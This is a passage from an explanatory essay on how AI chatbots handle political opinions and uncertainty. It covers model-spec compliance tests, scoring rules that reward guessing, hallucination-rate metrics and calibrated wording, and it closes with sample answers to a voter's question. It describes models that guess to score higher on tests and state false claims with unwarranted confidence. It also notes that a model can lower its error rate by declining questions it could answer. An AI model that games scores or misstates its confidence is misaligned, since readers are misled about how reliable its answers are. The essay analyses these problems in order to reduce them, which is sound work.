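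The number of people an AI system reaches is another reason for it to be reserved about its opinions. If 100 million people ask the same chatbot about a referendum and its opinion persuades one in a hundred of them, it has moved a million votes in the same direction. A thousand newspaper columnists with the same total audience might persuade as many people, but they would disagree with one another, so much of their influence would cancel out. Their mistakes would partly cancel out too, while the chatbot would repeat the same mistake to all 100 million people. This argument applies even if the chatbot's opinion is well founded, since nobody can be sure of that beforehand.

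But reaching many people is also a reason to answer plainly. A chatbot that told 100 million people that nobody knows whether smoking causes cancer would do far more harm than Dunn could with one review.

So the dispute is largely about which questions call for reticence. OpenAI drew its test topics from party platforms and cultural issues, which is a sensible way to find questions on which a model might show bias. Party disagreement would be a bad basis for deciding when a model should keep quiet, though, because a party could then stop the model from stating any finding by opposing it. Anthropic wants Claude to represent several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus", which is a better criterion. The constitution adds that reticence doesn't justify false balance, and that Claude should generally speak plainly where the evidence is clear.

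Many political questions have a factual part and a moral part. Whether the death penalty deters murder is a factual question, and a model should report how strong the evidence is, even if it is weak. Whether the state may execute people if doing so deters murder is a moral question, and a system that serves everyone has good reason to set out the arguments and leave the choice to the user. This division is itself political, since people disagree about which facts matter, so a developer can't avoid judgment altogether. But a claim about deterrence is still easier to check than a claim that a whole answer is neutral.

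An editor can correct for Boyd's opinion because he states it. A model that never states a view may still favor one side in the facts it selects, and its users will find that bias harder to notice and correct for. A developer who asks a model to withhold its views therefore has more need to test it for unequal coverage.

The political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. After a small change to the instructions, many models gave more neutral answers, which more users trusted. This is useful to a company that wants wide trust, but trust isn't the same as accuracy. When the evidence favors one side, a model could gain the other side's trust by giving vaguer answers.

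### Whether models follow the rules

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document last updated in August 2026, sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that a user can override only with an explicit instruction, so a model shouldn't drift toward a user's politics because of her tone. The company also promises never to deliberately compromise objectivity through hidden instructions in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* adds that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion, provided that the model doesn't cause significant harm, so a model has to justify refusing a political question.

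Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec, using 596 short conversations, each with a note on what compliance would mean. GPT-5 Thinking graded every reply five times from 1 to 7, and a reply passed if its median grade was 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied 72 percent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 percent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 percent. The model that did the grading scored highest, which may be a coincidence. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since a trivial lapse counts as much as a serious one. *SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit, used 2,360 prompts to compare 16 models with the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and also found consistent gaps between the rules and what the models did.

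### Why training can reward guessing

After a model has learned to predict text, its makers train it further by rewarding good answers. Many of the questions have known answers, and the simplest way to score them is to give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. "I don't know" then gets the same score as a wrong answer. If a model has a 5 percent chance of guessing the year in which an obscure bridge opened, guessing scores 0.05 points on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so the training will favor guessing.

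Public tests often have the same flaw. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, one answers "I don't know", while the other guesses and gets a fifth right. The guesser scores 68 and the honest model 60, so the guesser ranks higher even though it gave 32 false answers.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 3 and "I don't know" earns 0, a model with confidence *p* in its answer can expect

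*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3.

This is above zero only if *p* is above 75 percent. Under this rule the honest model still scores 60, and the guesser falls to 68 − 96 = −28. A smaller penalty lowers the threshold, to 50 percent if a wrong answer loses 1 point.

The size of the penalty for a wrong answer matters as much as having one. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from 2024, ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Few people would object to this order, but a model can't use it to decide when to guess. That decision depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and the difference is greater for a question about a drug dose than for one in a pub quiz.

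Penalties also work only if the model's confidence reflects how likely its answers are to be right. A model that is 90 percent confident in guesses that are usually wrong will keep making them. *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) argues that simple penalties also ignore how a model distributes the rest of its confidence. If two models each put 55 percent on the same wrong answer, both give that answer and lose the same number of points. But if the first puts its remaining 45 percent on a different wrong answer and the second puts it on "I don't know", the second was closer to declining. The paper proposes a score that distinguishes them.

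Leading models still differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, out of all the questions it fails to answer correctly. The firm's November 2026 post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* reported a rate of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort on its AA-Omniscience test. Its October 2026 post *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* gave rates of 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

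These rates measure how often a model gives a false answer when it doesn't give a correct one, not the share of all its answers that are false. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 6 of the other 10 has a rate of 60 percent. One that answers 30 correctly and guesses wrongly on 7 of the other 70 has a rate of only 10 percent, though it gives more false answers. A model could also get a rate of 0 by never answering anything. A low rate is therefore a good sign only if the model also answers many questions correctly. Otherwise, its makers may have reduced false certainty by making it decline questions it could have answered.

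### Matching the words to the confidence

A penalty for wrong answers can teach a model when to answer, but not how to express its confidence. Under the 3-point rule, a model should answer whether it is 76 or 99 percent confident, and it may write the same unqualified sentence in both cases.

Researchers can estimate a model's confidence by looking at the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, asking it the same question many times, or asking it for a percentage. Suppose a model is asked ten times when a bridge opened, and answers 1931 six times and 1932 or 1933 the rest. If it writes "The bridge opened in 1931" without qualification, it sounds more confident than it is. Models do this often, and state false claims as firmly as true ones.

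Cole makes the same mistake if she writes "certainly" only to please editors. The fix is to write "probably 1931" or the less precise "in the early 1930s", which is almost certainly true. If the model answered 1931 every time and was wrong, rewording wouldn't help, because its confidence itself would be at fault. Good calibration also doesn't require much knowledge. A small model can judge when it is likely to be right as well as far larger ones do, even though it gets many more answers wrong.

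In 2025 the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported experiments in which people who read AI models' usual explanations overestimated how accurate the models' answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect each model's own confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A developer can therefore mislead readers by training a model to give long explanations, even if the model never uses words like "certainly".

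The opposite mistake is to hedge everything. If a chatbot attaches "this may not be accurate" to every reply, readers learn nothing from the warning. The warning is useful when most answers don't have it. Suppose that 10 percent of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and that it hedges on 60 percent of the wrong ones and 10 percent of the right ones. An answer with a hedge then has a 40 percent chance of being wrong, and an answer without one has a chance of about 5 percent.

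OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant that was meant to reduce both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing". The notes give no figures for either, and the two aims can easily conflict, because the quickest way to reduce caveats is to remove them all. An answer about whether vaccines cause autism is more accurate without "some people believe", which would create the same false balance that misleads television viewers. But removing a caveat from an answer about an obscure bridge may make it less accurate.

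The August 2026 update to the Model Spec clarifies what a model should do when a question rests on a false or unsupported premise. For example, a user who had read Ames's review might ask why the researchers picked their measure after seeing the results. The model should point out that they chose it in advance. If it instead offered three plausible reasons, it would repeat Ames's distortion, even if the reasons were balanced and carefully hedged.

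### One question and five answers

Suppose a political party promises that the national health service will pay for the remedy from the small trial, and a voter asks a chatbot whether the service should pay for it. The chatbot has the trial report and the record of the hundred earlier remedies. It could answer badly in four ways.

- "Yes. In a placebo-controlled trial, patients who took the remedy did better on the measure that the researchers had chosen in advance." Every word about the trial is true, but the answer leaves out its size and the ninety-five failures, so it distorts the facts.
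- "No. People should pay for their own medicine, and this promise is a bribe." The chatbot gives a political opinion where its role calls for reticence, and tells the voter nothing about the remedy.
- "No. The remedy certainly doesn't work." This is false certainty, since five similar remedies did work and the new trial was positive.
- "This is a controversial subject with strong views on both sides, and nobody can know whether the remedy works." This sounds the most neutral of the four, but it urges ignorance about a question on which there is plenty of evidence.

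A good answer might read: "The remedy probably doesn't work. It did better than a placebo, but the trial had only forty patients, and 95 of 100 similar remedies failed in large trials. Together these results suggest about a one in six chance that it works. We would know much more after a large trial. Whether the health service should pay for it before then depends on the price and what else the money could buy, and people who agree on the evidence can disagree about that."

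The chatbot gives a firm answer about the remedy but is reserved about the promise. It should give the same figure, one in six, to a supporter of the party and to an opponent, which a developer can check by asking the question once as each. The chatbot should also be able to show how it reached Boyd's figure, so that a voter who distrusts his starting point can substitute her own.
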